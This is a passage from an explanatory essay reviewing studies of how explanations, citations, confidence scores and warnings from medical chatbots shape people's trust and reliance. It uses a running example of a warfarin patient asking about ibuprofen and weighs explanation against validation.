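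The AI Act requires automatic logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. That would have been long enough in his case, but the Act does not specifically require the logs to contain enough information to rerun an answer. A hospital with its own chatbot could store the full log with the patient's medical record, under the same access rules and for the same length of time.

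## What explanations do for the people who read them

An investigator with a full log can test what caused an answer. Patients and doctors usually see only the reply, perhaps with a reason, a link or a confidence score. Experiments on how these additions affect readers measure several outcomes. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman that it warned her against ibuprofen because she takes warfarin. She may then understand what the advice depends on, trust the chatbot more, get better at noticing its errors, or make a better decision about her knee. None of these guarantees the others. More trust is an improvement only if the answers deserve it, so an experiment that measures trust alone can't show whether an explanation helped.

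### An early test with symptom checkers

Before generative chatbots became common, many symptom-checking apps gave a one-sentence reason for their diagnosis. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, tested such reasons on 750 healthy people in the UK. Each watched a three-minute video of a chatbot diagnosing either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head. The video ended in one of four ways, shown here for temporal arteritis:

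- The chatbot named the symptoms that counted most, which were severe pain at the temples and a painful scalp and jaw.
- It said that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received this diagnosis.
- It gave a counterfactual: without the scalp and jaw pain, it would have suggested migraine.
- It gave no reason.

Participants then answered 12 questions about how much they trusted and understood the explanation. The type of explanation made no significant difference for migraine (p = 0.65), and the evidence of a difference for temporal arteritis was weak at best (p = 0.09). The disease mattered more, with ratings differing significantly between the two diseases when the chatbot named symptoms (p = 0.001), cited other patients (p = 0.049) or gave no reason (p = 0.006). The difference narrowly missed significance when the chatbot gave a counterfactual explanation (p = 0.053).

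Woodcock and colleagues conclude that explanations matter more when people know little about the disease. The evidence is weak, because ratings also differed between the diseases when the chatbot gave no explanation. The experiment also couldn't test whether explanations help people catch mistakes, because the researchers made sure the videos were medically accurate. They took the reasons in the explanations from a doctor's knowledge, not from the output of a working system.

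### Asking questions about a prediction

A conversation might improve understanding, because people can ask about whatever they find unclear. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a conversational assistant with a dashboard of charts. Both used the same methods, including SHAP scores and counterfactuals, to explain the same small classifier, which predicts heart disease from 13 facts about a patient.

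Ten people with healthcare backgrounds took part, but the researchers excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI use or other improper participation. With the assistant, four of the remaining five found the feature that had contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that mattered most across all patients. On a five-point scale, their median ratings for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding were two points higher for the assistant than for the dashboard. Median ratings of trust were the same.

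These results are only suggestive because the study had five participants. One answer shows that a conversation can also mislead. When asked which model made the predictions, one participant answered Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the conversation. A decision tree made the predictions, and the language model never received the results of the explanation methods. Someone who makes this mistake may judge a medical prediction by how well the language model writes.

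### Trust and accuracy

Readers' trust is fairly easy to change. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but trusted them no more with five than with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so at least some readers seem to have noticed whether a citation was relevant.

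Confidence displays have smaller effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The medical question asked for the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The correct answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice daily, and the incorrect one gave 500 mg. The researchers added sources or a sign of high or low confidence to some screenshots, regardless of whether the answer was right.

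On a five-point scale, people rated correct answers 0.15 points more accurate than incorrect ones. Labelling an answer high-confidence rather than low-confidence raised its rating by the same amount, even though the labels carried no information about whether the answer was correct. The type of display had little effect on trust, and that effect disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. People were more sceptical about the medical answers, but this did not make them noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

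Confidence scores are also easy to misunderstand. In Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight chatbot users, some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer for her.

General warnings can reduce trust without helping people decide when to rely on a chatbot. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, gave 384 people a series of cards about the risks of language models, while another 116 saw only a standard disclaimer. Trust was 0.45 standard deviations lower among those who read the cards, but their confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot did not rise. Adding an explanation of how language models work had no significant effect on either outcome. Many readers wrote that they should verify important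 information, but few said what they would check or how. The study did not test whether people became better at rejecting wrong answers, so lower trust may have led them to reject some good advice as well.

### When the answer is wrong

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately and together. They gave 308 people eight difficult two-choice questions on general knowledge, each with a chatbot's answer. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph explaining why it was supposedly correct, three links to sources, both, or neither.

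| | Neither | Explanation only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participant right, averaged over both | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

The explanations made people more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether or not it was right. For wrong answers alone, the increase was 4.6 points, which could be due to chance. Links reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, although people opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had them. Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people agreed with those answers less often.

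Which design is better depends partly on how often the chatbot is right. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, those who saw only explanations would be right 72% of the time, compared with 69% for those who saw only links. But the explanation group would also accept a wrong answer to 8.3% of all questions, compared with 6.8% for the link group. For a question about warfarin, the increase in wrong answers accepted could matter more than the gain in accuracy.

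*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar effect when people can't check the answer themselves. Both the model's step-by-step reasoning and explanations written afterwards made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct.

More detailed information about uncertainty does not necessarily help either. In Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people without medical jobs answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

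People in all four groups were right 62% to 66% of the time, with no significant differences between groups, and accepted about half of the wrong answers. Agreement with the model was higher when single words were shaded (73%, up from 67%), but this could be chance because the researchers tested about ten outcomes. The diagram made people less confident in their own answers, yet their odds of opening a link were less than half those of the group shown no uncertainty information. Some may have felt that studying the diagram counted as checking the answer, but the scores came from the model itself, and models are often confident when they are wrong.

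People seem to catch errors mainly when they know something about the subject. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people chatbot advice on familiar problems such as heartburn and chest pain. Depending on the scenario, only 11% to 36% judged the wrong advice to be accurate. The chatbot's tone made little difference, and disclaimers had mixed effects. These figures are rough because the researchers decided which advice was wrong without a clinician and did not vary features such as tone and disclaimers independently.

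In one comparison in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers followed 84.7% of correct answers and 58.7% of incorrect ones. When the chatbot wrote in the formal style of a health department, they followed 90.5% of its correct answers and 9.1% of its incorrect ones. One worker who already knew an answer said the official style made her slow down and compare it with the chatbot's. A patient who does not know that warfarin and ibuprofen interact could not make that comparison.

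### Doctors and supportive citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answers with the passages it cited. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

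The average hides a large difference in how they treated the model's advice:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, most doctors gave up their own correct one. This doesn't prove that the citation persuaded them, because they rated the passages after seeing the model's answer. A doctor who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely both to call a passage supportive and to switch. The second row also covers only 48 decisions. The overall gain in accuracy is also uncertain, because no group reconsidered the questions without the model.

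These results do not necessarily contradict those of Kim and colleagues, whose links made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Those links mostly led to accurate pages, which could expose an error. Chanda and colleagues' doctors read passages that the system had selected, and the 35% comes only from cases where a passage appeared to back the wrong answer. A citation that exposes an error can help, but one that merely covers the right disease or drug may make the error more convincing.

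Medical training does not remove the problem. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Experience helps to some extent. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system reduced the accuracy of mammogram ratings from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers. The experiment involved no language model and no explanations, so it shows only how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a specialist.

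### False reassurance, and the case for explaining anyway

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods are unlikely to make AI decisions about individual patients more trustworthy or less biased. An explanation of one decision may be wrong or incomplete, and the doctor must still judge whether the reason is a good one. If the reason sounds sensible, the doctor may feel that someone has checked the decision when nobody has. A reason built after the decision can also make the doctor wrongly believe they understand the system better. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding" in an article that HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises.

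Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on validation instead, which means testing a system thoroughly on many cases, including some from outside the place that developed it. For the knee question, a company could collect 1,000 messages from people who take blood thinners and ask about painkillers, and count how many replies contain the warning. If 990 do, that is better evidence of the chatbot's safety than a good reason attached to one reply.

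The first of two main replies is that explanations help find faults that validation misses. A chatbot might pass the test of 1,000 messages and still drop its warning when a relative recommends ibuprofen, because few of the messages mentioned a relative. An attribution score or an edited message could reveal this. Ghassemi accepts much of this reply. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of her talks, explanations should be used to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to show explanations to people who are making decisions about one patient.

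The second reply is that patients need something they can dispute. If the woman stopped taking warfarin in March and the chatbot says its warning depends on her taking it, she can correct the mistake. A validation score of 99% gives her nothing to correct. But her correction helps only if the explanation is faithful. If the chatbot actually gave the warning because of her age, correcting her medication list would not change the answer.

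The experiments support the warning about false reassurance, at least for written reasons and citations. Some evidence also supports it for methods closer to those Ghassemi and colleagues had in mind. *From model failure to system harm* reports that a systematically biased AI system lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and that image-based explanations did not significantly protect them. The experiments provide little evidence on the two replies, because none measured whether developers found more faults or whether patients successfully challenged bad advice. Nor did any compare a faithful explanation of a chatbot's answer with an unfaithful one, so they can't show whether knowing the real cause of an answer would help people more than a plausible reason does.

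### What each reader needs to know

The woman with the sore knee first needs to know that she should avoid ibuprofen, ask about paracetamol, and get help quickly if she notices signs of bleeding. She then needs to see the fact the advice depends on, in a form she can correct, such as "Your record lists warfarin. Tell me if you no longer take it." A score of 0.52 for the word "warfarin" would not help her. A counterfactual could even be dangerous, because if the chatbot says it would not have warned her had she not been taking warfarin, she might skip a few doses so that she can take ibuprofen.

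Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot meet patients' interests. The example partly supports them, since she could not learn what to do or which fact to correct from even a perfectly accurate account of the model's computation.

The patient's pharmacist has to decide whether the advice is right, so the most useful information may be what the chatbot did not take into account. The pharmacist needs the passage the warning was based on, the medication list with its date, and any sign that the chatbot lacked a recent kidney result or ignored the stomach ulcer. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians were often sceptical because they couldn't see how the system had gathered its evidence. Participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) wanted missing information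 about how reliable the explanations were and how uncertain the prediction was. They also objected to getting the same kinds of argument for every case, and suggested giving less experienced doctors more detail.

The explanation also has to be short enough to read. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) did not give doctors the model's reasoning, largely because it was too long to review before they saw the patient. The study suggests the reasoning would probably not improve their diagnoses anyway, but it did not test this.

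The chatbot's developer needs evidence from many conversations. Suppose that adding a sister's recommendation to messages like this one lowers the share of replies with a warning from 90% to 80%. The woman got her warning, so neither she nor her pharmacist has reason to complain, and no explanation of her reply would reveal that other patients got no warning. The developer can find this fault only by running the messages with and without the recommendation. To fix it, the developer also needs to know whether the recommendation affects the model directly or changes which leaflets the search finds.
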